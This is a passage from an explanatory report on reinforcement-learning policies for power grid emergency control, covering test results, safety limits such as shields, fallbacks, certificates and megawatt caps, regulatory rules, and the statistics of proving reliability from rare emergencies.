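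The scoring also favoured the policy because it was trained to maximise this reward, while the relays followed their own thresholds. The comparison leaves out the 498 scenarios in which the right action was to shed no load, so a controller that sometimes disconnects customers after a harmless fault could still do well on the other 462.

The result from Huang and colleagues is a point in favour of learned policies. They trained a policy on three fault locations and tested it on 30, at levels of demand not used in training, and it usually did better than relays of the kind utilities use. The network of lines, the three substations and the mix of loads stayed the same throughout. The researchers did not test the policy with a line or generator already out of service, which is how real emergencies often begin.

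Raising the two motor parameters by 10 percent was meant to simulate errors in the grid model. It hurt model predictive control badly because that method continued to plan with the old values. Huang and colleagues call their own method "model-free" because it does not consult a model when choosing an action. But it learned entirely from a simulator, so a large enough error in that model would affect it too. The two changes may also have partly cancelled each other out, since raising the voltage below which motors stall makes stalling more likely, while lengthening the time that voltage must stay low before they stall makes it less likely.

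The learned policy's clearest advantage was speed. It needed 0.13 seconds of computing for an eight-second event, while model predictive control needed 23.73 seconds, about three times the length of the event and too slow to control it, however good its plans were. The policy was fast because the computationally heavy search had been done beforehand, during training.

### The brake again, with a neural network

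Huang and colleagues also returned to the four-generator grid and its brake. This time the network received the angle and speed of every generator directly, so nobody had to decide in advance which two quantities mattered. The reward penalised speed deviations and use of the brake, and deducted 1,000 points if the generators fell out of step.

All the training faults occurred at node 3 and lasted between 0.581 and 0.585 seconds. Without the brake, the grid could survive a fault of up to 0.583 seconds, so the policy trained on faults just below and just above that limit.

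The test covered 220 scenarios with faults at all ten nodes lasting from 0.3 to 0.7 seconds. In some, the researchers raised or lowered each load by up to 180 megawatts, and in others they changed the flow between the two halves of the grid by up to 100 megawatts. The generators stayed in step every time, and the policy left the brake off when there was no fault. When the researchers added small random errors to the measurements, the policy also scored better than the older method of dividing the state into cells.

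This is a perfect record, but the grid would likely have survived many of the shorter faults without any braking, so braking probably saved it fewer than 220 times. The longer faults were extreme by real standards, lasting more than ten times as long as the one that began the 2011 blackout. The grid was also tiny, and its layout never changed.

### From a test grid to a utility's data

The 2019 method could not have scaled to a real grid, which has thousands of nodes, because its network produced a separate estimate for every combination of actions. With three substations there are eight combinations, but with 258 there are $2^{258}$, a number with 78 digits.

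PNNL worked on this problem with Google Research, the western US utility PacifiCorp and the software company V&R Energy in a project called HADREC. The project ran from August 2019 to November 2022 with funding from the US Department of Energy's research agency ARPA-E. The team switched to a network that directly sets how much load to shed at each substation. To train it, a program makes many copies of the network with slightly different weights, tests them on simulated faults, and shifts the weights towards those of the copies that scored best. The copies can run on separate processors, so a supercomputer can train a much larger policy in a reasonable time.

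In the talk *Convergence of AI, Physics, Computing, and Control for Intelligent Power System Control*, Huang (2023), first author of the 2019 study, reported results for a synthetic version of the Texas grid. The policy received 726 voltages and 258 load levels, and it could shed load at 258 places. The team trained it for about two days on 14,000 scenarios, which combined 100 grid conditions with 140 fault locations and used only 0.1-second faults. They then tested it on 56,000 scenarios, which combined 200 conditions with 280 locations and used faults of 0.08 to 0.4 seconds. The policy scored higher than rule-based UVLS in 99.7 percent of the test scenarios and shed 26 percent less load on average.

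These results show that learned policies can work beyond toy grids, and faults up to four times as long as any in training are a serious test. In the remaining 0.3 percent of scenarios, about 170, the policy did no better than the rules. The training and test conditions also came from the same two simulated months on the same grid. A new season, a new power line or a different mix of generators could differ more from the training conditions than any of the 56,000 scenarios did.

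*Learning and Fast Adaptation for Grid Emergency Control* (2022), from the same project, acknowledges that earlier learned policies coped poorly with a wide range of conditions and adapted slowly to new ones. The remedy was to give the policy a few extra inputs that describe the conditions it is working in. When the grid changes, a program searches for the input values that give the best results and leaves the rest of the policy unchanged.

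On a 300-node test grid, the search took 5.3 minutes to adapt the policy, compared with 11.6 hours to train it from scratch. The adapted policy then needed 0.7 seconds of computing, compared with 63.3 seconds for model predictive control. Operators could therefore update a policy many times a day as wind and demand changed, which nobody does with fixed settings. But 5.3 minutes is far too long once an emergency has begun, so the policy can't be adapted again in time if the disturbance creates a situation unlike the one it was just adapted to.

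For the most realistic tests, PacifiCorp supplied 30 planning cases and 1,008 snapshots of grid conditions from its control-room system. The team examined 1,459 conditions from all four seasons on the western US grid and chose representative ones for training and testing on a model with about 20,000 nodes. PNNL reports that the policy met the targets agreed with ARPA-E but does not say how much load the policy shed.

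The team built a hybrid that could switch between the learned policy and rule-based control, depending on which was more reliable in the current conditions. They tested it on the Texas grid with 110 base cases, including 20 extreme faults, and then on the 20,000-node model.

### What the reported gains compare

PNNL's published figures for this work use different measures. For the early algorithm, PNNL (2019) reported 20 to 65 percent fewer affected customers in initial tests. Two years later, PNNL expected HADREC to cut reaction time 60-fold and improve recovery time by at least 10 percent. At the end of the project, it reported that response time had improved by about 20 percent and that 70 percent less generation was disconnected.

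The 60-fold figure is consistent with a comparison with human operators. In PNNL's account of current practice, operators decide what to do after an alarm, and the project aimed to cut that time from minutes to seconds. The figure provides little evidence about whether a learned policy is faster than a relay, which acts immediately or after a set delay.

The 70 percent figure does involve automatic protection, but Huang traces it to a single case study. In that simulation of the PacifiCorp system, the learned policy disconnected one 300-megawatt generator, while out-of-step protection disconnected eight with a total output of about 1,000 megawatts. Out-of-step protection reacts to generators that are losing or have lost step with the grid, whereas disconnecting one generator early enough can keep the others in step. The example shows how much generation a well-chosen early action can keep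 connected, but not how often the policy would choose well.

PNNL said HADREC was meant to give operators fast, effective control actions and called the platform a decision-support tool, but it also spoke of automating the grid's response within seconds of a disturbance. By August 2022, the team had connected the software to V&R Energy's monitoring tools and tested it with data from control-room systems. None of the project's milestones involved letting the policy act on PacifiCorp's grid, and PNNL listed no follow-on funding. The team also released the software publicly so other utilities could build on it.

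### Newer results

Interest in learned policies has continued, including among grid companies. *Multi-objective deep reinforcement learning for frequency emergency control* (Lai, Zhou and Chen, 2026), whose listed affiliations include the State Grid Corporation of China, proposes a policy that adjusts generators and sheds load in stages to protect frequency while limiting the effect on voltage. It makes sense to treat the two together because a scheme designed for one can easily upset the other.

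Learned policies might also make emergencies less likely to escalate. Papadopoulos and colleagues trained a policy that switches lines and adjusts the output and voltage of generators, both before and after overloads appear. Compared with a policy trained only to avoid overloads, it kept the grid in conditions where oscillations died away faster and the grid could survive longer short circuits, with hardly any overloads. The researchers set aside 500 of 60,000 episodes for testing, but the same random process had generated all of them on the same nine-node grid, from the same starting state. They chose the size of the swings in demand themselves because they had no representative real data.

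The strongest recent result for stability after a fault comes from *Federated Physics-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Stability Control in Smart Grids*. In its setup, each of the ten generators on the 39-node grid has a battery controlled by a small neural network. Each network receives only five numbers: the deviations of its own generator's speed and angle from normal, its previous command, and the speed deviations of the two generators most strongly linked to its own. It then sets how much power the battery should absorb or supply.

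The networks first learned to imitate a simple conventional controller that uses only local measurements, because networks with random weights hardly ever steadied the grid and so had little success to learn from. They then improved by reinforcement learning. Every 100 episodes, a program combined the ten networks into a weighted average and gave each generator a copy, a technique called federated learning. Each copy then trained separately for 20 more episodes, because heavy generators need different handling from light ones.

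The researchers tested the five training faults and three new ones, each at durations of 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25 seconds. The learned controllers stabilized the grid in all 24 trials. The simple controller they had first learned to imitate failed in all 24, so reinforcement learning had clearly improved them. A conventional central controller, which needs information from the whole grid, also succeeded every time. However, it took 43 seconds on average, compared with 12 for the learned controllers, and used seven to 14 times as much power.

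Members of the same team had earlier trained networks purely to imitate a central controller, and found that closely matching its outputs did not reliably keep the grid stable after unfamiliar faults. Training a policy on what happens to the grid may therefore work better than teaching it to copy an expert. The finding is also a reason not to judge a policy by how closely it matches existing practice.

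Twenty-four trials are too few to reveal a rare failure, and the new faults resembled the training faults. All were short circuits on the same grid, each ended when protection equipment opened a single line, and none lasted longer than the longest training faults. The simulation tracked rotor angles and speeds, so it could not have shown a voltage collapse like the one caused by stalled air conditioners.

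The controllers also relied on information that might not be available on a real grid. After each fault, the study recalculated which generators were most strongly linked, using the correct grid layout with the faulty line removed. In a real emergency, operators or software would have to identify the missing line almost immediately and pass the right measurements between generators without errors or delay. The study leaves corrupted measurements, slow communication and lost data for future work.

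## The case for giving learned policies only limited authority

Learned policies usually beat fixed schemes in simulation, but even testing them on 56,000 simulated faults cannot rule out a rare and disastrous choice on a real grid. One way to address this is to restrict what the policy can do. If the grid can survive the worst action the policy is allowed to take, the grid operator does not need to know how often the policy will choose it.

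Limiting a learned policy's authority makes the engineers' task easier, because they have to show only that the grid can withstand each action the policy can take, not that the policy chooses well in every emergency. If there are few such actions, engineers can study them one at a time. However, the limit has to hold whatever the policy does, and the four kinds of limit that researchers and officials discuss most (advice, shields, fallback controllers and certificates) each rely on an assumption that can fail in a severe emergency.

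### Advice during an emergency and before it

A policy that only gives advice is safe as long as the person who approves its recommendations has time and some independent way to judge them. The fastest emergencies leave no time for this, but slower ones, such as the 2011 blackout, may leave enough.

Approval can also become a formality. An operator who has approved a hundred sound recommendations and has 30 seconds to consider the next will probably approve it too. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, discusses this risk and warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails.

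Advice is more useful when it comes before the emergency. Some grid companies prepare a table of emergency actions for presumed faults, and control equipment looks up the matching entry when a fault occurs. Bi, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Make Safe Decisions in Power System*, trained a neural network to write the entries. Given the grid's current condition, it chooses what share of the load to shed at each location to prevent a voltage collapse. They tested it on the 39-node grid and on a model of Guangdong's provincial grid.

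Because the entries exist before the fault, engineers could fully simulate each one and reject any that failed. This would restore much of the review that there isn't time for during an emergency. But the equipment would share a weakness of fixed schemes, since it would have no entry for a fault that nobody put on the list.

### Discouraging bad states and forbidding bad actions

Researchers often try to make a policy safe by changing its reward. Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Barrier Function-based Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Control of Power Systems*, added a barrier function to the reward of a load-shedding policy. A barrier function is a penalty that grows steeply as the grid approaches a limit. A simple one for a voltage $v$ that should stay above 0.90 of normal is

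$$B(v) = \frac{1}{v - 0.90}$$

The penalty is 10 at normal voltage, 100 at 0.91 and 1,000 at 0.901, so a policy trained with it learns to keep the voltage well above 0.90. Such training helped in the voltage tests described earlier, where policies with limits built into their training met targets that an ordinary policy missed.

A barrier function of this kind influences the network's weights during training, but the working controller does not calculate it, so in unfamiliar conditions the network can still choose an action that takes the voltage to 0.85. Bi and colleagues point out that penalty terms discourage violations but do not guarantee that a hard constraint holds.

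A hard constraint limits the policy's commands while the policy is running. A limiter that reduces any order above 300 megawatts to 300 works for every input, even one nobody anticipated. But it can't guarantee that the voltage will stay above 0.90, because the voltage depends on how the grid responds to the command. To enforce a limit on the grid's state, a controller has to predict that response, so the limit's reliability depends on the accuracy of the prediction.

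Bi and colleagues' method depends on such a prediction. A second network estimates the security margin, the distance between the grid's operating point and the boundary beyond which the grid would not recover. If the proposed action leaves too little margin, a program keeps adjusting the action in whichever direction raises the estimate fastest, until the estimated margin is large enough.

Bi and colleagues offer a proof that their correction makes risky actions secure, but in practice that security depends on a margin estimated by a neural network. Suppose a positive margin means recovery, the estimate for a proposed action is −0.02, and each extra percent of load shed adds 0.005. Shedding another 4 percent brings the estimate to zero. If the estimate was too high by 0.01, the true margin is still −0.01 and the voltage collapses.

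### Shields

A shield uses a simulator instead of a second network. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, whenever the policy proposes an action, the shield simulates the grid one step ahead and calculates the load on each line as a share of that line's rating. It allows the action only if

$$\max_{\ell}\, \hat\rho_\ell \le 0.98$$

where $\hat\rho_\ell$ is the predicted loading of line $\ell$. Otherwise the controller does nothing for that step. The study tested the shield on a 14-node grid after forcing a line out of service, in 20 episodes of up to 200 steps each.

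| Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak line loading | Vetoes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Ordinary policy with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Two-level policy with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The shield tripled the ordinary policy's survival time, but peak loading still averaged 1.14, well above the limit the shield was meant to enforce. This is probably because a shield can block a harmful action but cannot undo the outage, and a line that is already overloaded stays overloaded if nothing is done.

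The third controller used a policy to choose among a small set of network changes, and the shield checked each choice. It did best, but the shield stepped in only once every four episodes, so the improvement probably came mostly from the policy. On a larger grid, the ordinary policy survived all 200 steps without a shield, with nearly the same peak loading as the full system, so that test shows little about what the shield adds. The study is therefore more useful for illustrating how a shield works than for measuring how effective it is. It is also a rough draft by a single author, which still contains an instruction to insert the charts and gives two accounts of what happens after a veto.

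Adapting this shield to emergency control would be difficult. The study's simulator calculates only power flows and line loadings. An emergency shield would also have to simulate how the generators swing over several seconds, because an action that looks harmless at the next step may bring the grid down three seconds later. The total time available can be 0.2 seconds, and the simulation would have to finish in a small part of it.

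The author acknowledges that real use would need fast and reliable substitutes for the simulator, and leaves longer predictions to future work. The shield may also miss the policy's errors if the policy was trained on the same model that the shield uses. If that model has too few air-conditioner motors, for example, the policy may learn to shed too little load after a fault, and the shield will allow it because the voltage recovers in the model. Engineers could reduce this risk by building the shield on a separate model with more pessimistic assumptions, though it would then block more actions that would have worked.

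### Falling back to a simpler controller

Engineers can monitor the policy instead of checking each action, and hand control to a simpler scheme when something seems wrong. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the version used in vehicle safety. Designers define the conditions in which a system is meant to work, and detecting that the system has left those conditions triggers a safe fallback. CISA and its partners recommend a similar approach for infrastructure, with set thresholds for returning to conventional automation or manual control.

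The fallback can protect the grid only if it takes over while the grid can still be recovered. Suppose a monitor needs 0.3 seconds to detect that the policy is failing, and the switch takes another 0.1 seconds. If the frequency of a 50 hertz grid is falling at 1.25 hertz per second, it reaches 49.5 hertz in that time, and relays set to act at 49 hertz have not yet been triggered. At 5 hertz per second, it has already reached 48 hertz when the fallback takes over. Rotor angles can leave even less time. If the fallback starts a tenth of a second late, the generators may already be out of step.

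The monitor also has to detect the failure. This is easy when a controller has crashed or stopped sending commands, but a policy that sheds load in the wrong place still sends commands that look normal. The only sign of trouble is that the grid is getting worse, which happens in many emergencies even when the controller is working correctly.

Operators can avoid part of this difficulty by deciding before a disturbance whether to use the policy. Every few minutes, a program could compare the grid's demand, generation and lines in service with the training conditions, and turn the policy off if they differ too much. HADREC's hybrid control took a similar approach. But a grid that is within the training conditions when a disturbance begins may be far outside them a minute later if it loses one element after another, as it did in 2011.

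Relays that run alongside the policy and act on their own measurements need no switch, and no monitor has to determine first whether the policy is working. They can still act too late or respond badly to something the policy has already done.

### Certificates

A certificate is a mathematical proof that a controller keeps a stated model stable within a stated range of conditions. It usually relies on a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like the energy of a ball in a bowl. If friction always takes energy from the ball, it can never climb out and must eventually settle at the bottom. For a grid with state $x$, engineers look for a function $V(x)$ that is zero at the desired balance point, positive everywhere else, and always falling when the policy is in control:

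$$\dot V(x) = \nabla V(x)\cdot f(x,\pi(x)) < 0$$

Here $f$ is the model of the grid and $\pi$ is the policy. If this condition holds everywhere in a region $V(x) \le c$ except at the balance point, a grid that starts inside the region stays there and returns to balance.

A toy example makes the conditions clearer. Let $x$ be the distance from balance, and suppose that without control $\dot x = x$, so that any deviation grows. The controller pushes back with a strength of $2x$ but can supply at most 1 unit. For positive deviations,

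$$\dot x = x - \min(2x,\,1)$$

The certificate $V = x^2$ falls whenever the push is stronger than the drift. The push is stronger for every $x$ between 0 and 1 and for the corresponding negative deviations, so the certificate covers all deviations smaller than 1 in magnitude.

If the real grid instead drifts at $1.5x$, the controller can still correct small deviations, but beyond $x = 2/3$ the drift exceeds its maximum push of 1. A disturbance that takes the deviation to 0.8 is within the certified range, yet the deviation keeps growing. The proof is correct, but it assumed a grid with slower drift. Engineers could instead prove stability for every drift up to $1.5x$, but the certificate would then cover only deviations below $2/3$.

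Real grids make this much harder. The ten generators of the 39-node test grid together have 20 angles and speeds, not counting voltages or motors. The inequality has to hold at every combination of values, and checking a sample does not prove it for the rest. Bi and colleagues consider it difficult to build a suitable Lyapunov function for a complex system. Losing a line also changes $f$, so either each outage needs its own proof or one proof must cover them all. A certificate is most plausible for a small controller with a narrow task, and it does not cover an emergency in which a relay unexpectedly disconnects a power station that stays connected in the model.

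### A cap of 300 megawatts

Engineers can also limit a policy by limiting the equipment it controls. This requires no prediction of what the network will do.

In a hypothetical isolated 50 hertz region that uses 10,000 megawatts, under-frequency load-shedding relays shed 1,000 megawatts when frequency falls to 49 hertz, and further blocks at lower frequencies. Engineers leave the relays unchanged and add a learned policy that can shed load earlier. They connect the policy only to breakers that serve a total of 300 megawatts outside the relays' blocks, and they let only a person reconnect those customers. Even if the policy issued random commands, it could not shed more than 300 megawatts or switch customers on and off repeatedly.

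In a simplified example that ignores the brief dip before frequency settles, turbines and demand together make up 1,400 megawatts of a shortfall for each hertz that frequency falls below 50. A power station producing 1,500 megawatts disconnects. Without the policy, frequency would fall toward $50 - 1{,}500/1{,}400 = 48.93$ hertz, but when it reaches 49, the relays shed 1,000 megawatts of demand and it recovers to 49.64. If the policy sheds 300 megawatts first, the shortfall is 1,200 megawatts and frequency settles at 49.14, just above the point where the relays would act.

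| Event | Customers disconnected | Frequency settles at |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of 1,500 MW; policy absent or fails to act | 1,000 MW | 49.64 Hz |
| Loss of 1,500 MW; policy sheds 300 MW | 300 MW | 49.14 Hz |
| As above, but 600 MW of older generators then disconnect | 1,300 MW | 49.43 Hz |
| No disturbance; policy sheds 300 MW by mistake | 300 MW | 50.21 Hz |

The cap deals well with two kinds of failure. If the policy does nothing, the relays respond exactly as they would have without it. If it sheds load for no reason, customers using 300 megawatts lose power and frequency rises by about a fifth of a hertz, which a healthy grid should survive. The cap would also limit what an attacker who gained control of the policy could do.

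When the policy works, it can save 700 megawatts of customer load from disconnection. But early shedding can also do harm, as the third case in the table shows. By keeping frequency just above 49 hertz, the policy stops the relays from acting and leaves the grid running at 49.14 hertz. Suppose some older generators disconnect after ten seconds below 49.2 hertz. The grid then loses another 600 megawatts, frequency falls below 49 hertz, and the relays shed their 1,000 megawatts anyway. More customers lose power than if the policy had not acted, even though it shed a sensible amount in response to a real emergency.

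Location also matters, because disconnecting the 300 megawatts on the wrong side of a heavily loaded line sends more power across it and may trip it. In 2011, disconnecting generators in Mexico similarly increased the load on the lines into San Diego. A cap in megawatts limits the size of an action but not its consequences, so engineers would have to simulate the full 300 megawatts, and smaller amounts, at each location and in many grid conditions. The study would be large but finite, and they could do it without understanding the network.

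If twenty regions of one connected grid each install a copy of the policy, a shared flaw could make all of them shed load at once, so the grid must be able to survive the sudden loss of 6,000 megawatts of load. Planners also must not come to rely on the policy, for example by shrinking the first relay block, because its failure to act would then be dangerous.

The cap also limits the benefit. If the region is 4,000 megawatts short and $H$ is 4 seconds, immediately shedding 300 megawatts means that the frequency falls to 49 hertz in 0.43 seconds instead of 0.40. A cap this low makes an adaptive policy almost irrelevant in the largest emergencies, where it might help most.

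### How the rules for fixed schemes would apply

North American grid companies already have to show that the grid can survive certain errors by their remedial action schemes. Henneberg and Erwin, in *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes*, put the number of these schemes at about 550 in 2016, just over half in the western grid. The rules are in NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023). Before a scheme enters service, the regional coordinator, which oversees reliability across a wide area, reviews it and can withhold approval until the owner resolves any problems. Planners then re-evaluate each scheme at least every five years. Texas RE (2025), which enforces NERC's standards in Texas, listed 1 January 2026 as the initial date for those evaluations.

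It is unclear whether a learned policy would count as a RAS. NERC's definition covers schemes that detect "predetermined system conditions", and Henneberg and Erwin note that ordinary UFLS and UVLS relays come under other standards. However, NERC lists a centrally controlled UVLS scheme as an example of a RAS, and a policy that coordinates load shedding at several substations is very similar.

If the rules did apply, the owner would face two main tests. First, if a single component malfunctions and makes the scheme act when it should not, the grid must remain stable, without cascading or breaching its voltage and equipment limits. Second, if a single component breaks when the scheme is needed, the grid must still perform as well as the planning standard requires.

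These tests suit relays and communication links better than neural networks. When a policy chooses the wrong action in an unfamiliar emergency, no component has malfunctioned, because the network has computed its output correctly from its weights. Redundancy does not help either. Henneberg and Erwin mention schemes that act only if two of three devices agree, but three copies of the same network would all make the same mistake.

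NERC's "limited impact" category comes closer to what limited authority requires. It covers schemes whose inadvertent operation or failure to operate cannot cause or contribute to cascading, instability or uncontrolled separation. The definition applies regardless of why the scheme acted wrongly, so it could cover a bad decision as well as a broken part. The 300-megawatt policy might qualify if simulations showed that the grid could withstand its errors at every location. It would not qualify if early shedding could cause more generators to disconnect and start a cascade.

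NERC requires owners to test each scheme's function at least every six years, or every 12 years if it has limited impact. For a fixed scheme with a few triggers, engineers can feed in each condition and check the output. A policy with 110 inputs has too many possible conditions to test this way, so the test would mostly confirm that the measurements arrive and the breakers respond. Owners must also analyse every real operation, and every failure to operate, within 120 days. They must establish whether the conditions justified the action and whether the scheme worked as designed, helped, or caused any harm. For a learned policy, this review would be more informative than the functional test, but it comes only after an event.

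Retraining a policy may also require a new review. Under NERC's rules, a change to a scheme's logic must be reviewed unless it corrects an existing error, and the coordinator has up to four months to complete the review. Changing a threshold from 500 to 450 megawatts does not count as a change to the logic. New weights can alter a network's response to every input, so they look much more like new logic. HADREC's method for adapting a policy in 5.3 minutes changes only a few inputs that describe grid conditions, and an owner might argue that these are settings. A coordinator would have good reason to disagree if the new values could lead to actions that nobody had reviewed.

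### What agencies and grid operators ask for

CISA and its partners advise infrastructure owners to "limit active control" by AI without a human in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also advise owners to ask whether an established technology would meet the need before choosing AI. The guidance is not legally binding, and it does not forbid AI control without a human in the loop. But a person cannot be in the loop for an action that must happen in 0.2 seconds, so an owner who followed the advice would give a learned emergency policy a very small role or none.

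Grid engineers have mostly concentrated on uses of machine learning other than emergency control. For CIGRE's *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, an international group of engineers and researchers surveyed 109 people in 26 countries in late 2022 and early 2023. More than half worked for system operators. The group chose five uses to study in depth, based on their maturity and the industry's interest: forecasting renewable output, assessing whether the grid could withstand possible faults, managing alarms, inspecting equipment from images, and relieving congestion. None involves automatic emergency control. The survey is old by the standards of AI, but the more recent statements from ERCOT and PJM suggest the same priorities.

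The European Union has gone further and written requirements into law. Its AI Act classes AI systems used as safety components in electricity supply as high-risk. When adopted in 2024, the Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for its main duties for such systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as 2 December 2027. Al-Refai and colleagues note that the Act treats transparency and human oversight as conditions for responsible use of high-risk systems. For example, people must be able to interrupt a system so that it stops in a safe state.

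A learned policy with full control of load shedding would struggle to meet that requirement, since there may be no safe state in which to stop halfway through a collapse. People would have to oversee it beforehand, by deciding when to arm it and how much load it may shed. A policy that can shed only a limited amount of load, and that acts before relays that are left unchanged, fits the requirement better because the relays can still act if someone switches the policy off.

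## How much can a short record of emergencies prove?

An operator who lets a learned policy shed up to 300 megawatts might hope to raise the limit after a few years of good results. Skeptics reply that real emergencies are too rare for that record to prove much. Part of this disagreement is about simple arithmetic.

### What a run of successes rules out

Suppose a policy fails with the same probability $p$ each time an emergency activates it, independently of the other activations. The chance of $n$ successes in a row is then $(1-p)^n$. A policy that fails one time in ten has a 35 percent chance of handling ten emergencies without a failure, so ten successes are weak evidence that a policy fails less often than one time in ten.

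Statisticians turn this into an upper limit by finding the failure probability at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works for large $n$ because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

| Activations without a failure | Upper limit on failure probability | Time needed at two a year |
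|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 1.5 years |
| 10 | 26% | 5 years |
| 24 | 11.7% | 12 years |
| 59 | 5% | 30 years |
| 299 | 1% | 150 years |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1,500 years |

These limits are at 95 percent confidence, which means that a system with a worse failure rate would have had at most a 5 percent chance of producing the clean record, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. It does not mean that the true failure rate has a 95 percent chance of being below the limit. A policy with 24 successes may be excellent, but the record cannot rule out a failure rate of about one in nine.

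A single failure on the record raises the number of activations needed to show a failure rate below 1 percent from 299 to 473, which would take about 237 years at two activations a year.

The time needed depends just as much on the failure rate the policy has to match. Supporters of learned policies can fairly argue that this should be the failure rate of the existing fixed scheme. If that scheme fails one time in ten, 29 activations without a failure would show that the policy is no worse, which would take about 15 years. If it fails one time in a hundred, the test would again take 150 years.

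### How often the chance comes

Two activations a year is an assumption, and blackout records provide only a loose check on it. *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* (Carreras, Newman and Dobson, 2016) uses 185 records of lost load in the western North American grid over 22 years, or about eight a year. If each had tested the policy, 299 tests would take about 36 years.

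However, these records cover reportable blackouts, whether or not an automatic scheme acted. The reporting rules apply to uncontrolled losses of 300 megawatts or more for over 15 minutes, emergency load shedding of 100 megawatts or more, and outages that affect more than 50,000 customers for an hour, among other events. Operators can shed 100 megawatts by hand, so some of the records may involve no automatic scheme. The records also leave out cases in which a RAS disconnects a generator and saves the grid without cutting off any customers.

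Very large emergencies are much rarer. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research centre UKERC, quotes Keith Bell as putting major outages affecting large regions or whole countries at one or two a year worldwide. A scheme may also go decades before its first activation, and the scheme that separated San Diego in 2011 had never acted before. If a policy replaced a scheme that acts once every five years, 299 activations would take about 1,500 years. North American owners must analyse every operation of a remedial action scheme (RAS), so an operator there could replace the assumed rate with a count of past operations for the schemes the policy would take over.

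### Twenty-four successes, or three

The battery controllers in *Federated Physics-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Stability Control in Smart Grids* stabilized a simulated grid in all 24 trials. If the trials were independent, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the failure rate would be 11.7 percent.

The trials covered eight faults, each at three durations. Controllers that can handle a fault lasting 0.25 seconds will very probably handle the same fault when it lasts 0.15 seconds, so the shorter trials add little evidence. Counting each fault once leaves eight successful tests, which put the upper limit on the failure rate at 31 percent. The controllers had also trained on five of the eight faults, two of which the researchers had given extra weight. That leaves three unfamiliar faults, and three successes give a limit of 63 percent.

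A large test set can also contain far fewer independent tests than its size suggests. The 56,000 test scenarios for the learned policy on the synthetic Texas grid combined only 200 grid conditions with 280 fault locations. If the policy's failures depended mainly on the grid condition, the number of independent tests would be closer to 200. A perfect score would then put the upper limit on the failure rate at 1.5 percent, compared with 0.005 percent for 56,000 independent tests.

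Even the 63 percent figure is generous to the policy, because the formula assumes that each kind of emergency appears in the tests as often as it does in service. The researchers chose the three faults, all of the same type. Suppose a policy handles every emergency in the easiest 90 percent and fails in half of the rest, for a true failure rate of 5 percent. It would pass 1,000 tests drawn only from the easy 90 percent, and the formula would put its failure rate below 0.3 percent.

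### When failures come in clusters

Independence is more plausible for real emergencies than for simulated ones. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, consider it reasonable for a system that is rarely called on and returns to its normal state in between, which describes most emergency control. Blackout records partly support this, since Carreras and colleagues found that the gaps between blackouts fit random triggers whose rate drifts slowly over the years. Independence would be less plausible for two emergencies in the same week with the same power stations out of service.

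Salako and Zhao use a model with two quantities: $x$, the overall probability of failure, and $\lambda$, the probability that a failure follows a failure. In this model, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is

$$(1-x)\left(1-\frac{x(1-\lambda)}{1-x}\right)^{n-1}$$

If $\lambda$ equals $x$, the test results are independent and the formula reduces to $(1-x)^n$. A policy that fails 1 percent of the time then has a 5 percent chance of passing all 299 tests. If $\lambda$ is 0.9, failures come in clusters of about ten and the same policy has a 73 percent chance of passing them all, so a clean record proves very little.

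Salako and Zhao also show that if an assessor starts with too little confidence in a system, a long clean record can eventually lower that confidence. Such a record is consistent with a reliable system, but also with an unreliable one whose next cluster of failures has not begun. In some cases, a few isolated failures would leave the assessor more confident than no failures would, because they are evidence against clustering.

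### The limits of testing, and an exception

Software engineers faced the same problem with aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test a typical requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement fails about once in ten billion hours, so engineers testing one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years.

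Finding and fixing faults does not shorten the testing time enough. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, removing six faults cut the failure rate from 98 percent of inputs to less than 0.1 percent. If the trend continued, the program would reach the aircraft standard after 23 fixes, but finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that an observer who starts with no opinion and sees a system run for some period without failing should give even odds that it will last as long again. Twelve years without a failure would thus give even odds of another twelve. Anyone who wants much more assurance has to get most of it from sources other than the record.

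A repair can introduce a new fault, so engineers cannot simply carry over the record from before the repair. This is a serious problem for learned policies, because an operator who retrained or adapted one every day would never build up a long record for any one version.

Emergency control does not need to meet aircraft standards, but field experience cannot prove that it meets even a much lower standard. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance that barred anyone from assuming safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Demonstrating that rate would take about 30,000 activations without a failure, or 15,000 years at two activations a year.

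Butler and Finelli's paper also contains an exception that helps supporters of learned policies. The impossibly long test times apply to systems that receive many inputs per second. If a system acts only once a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough to meet the aircraft standard. Butler and Finelli set this case aside because flight controls do not act so rarely, but emergency controllers do. At the pace of the training run on the 39-node grid, simulating an eight-second emergency takes about five seconds, so 299 tests would take 25 minutes and 30,000 would take less than two days.

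Looking back after two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that cheap computing has made very extensive testing feasible, but say the doubt then shifts to the test equipment and to whatever decides if the system's response was correct. They also reject the common reading of their earlier paper as a fixed limit for all software. The 150-year figure is therefore a strong argument against relying on field experience, but a much weaker one against statistical testing in general.

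### Starting with some confidence

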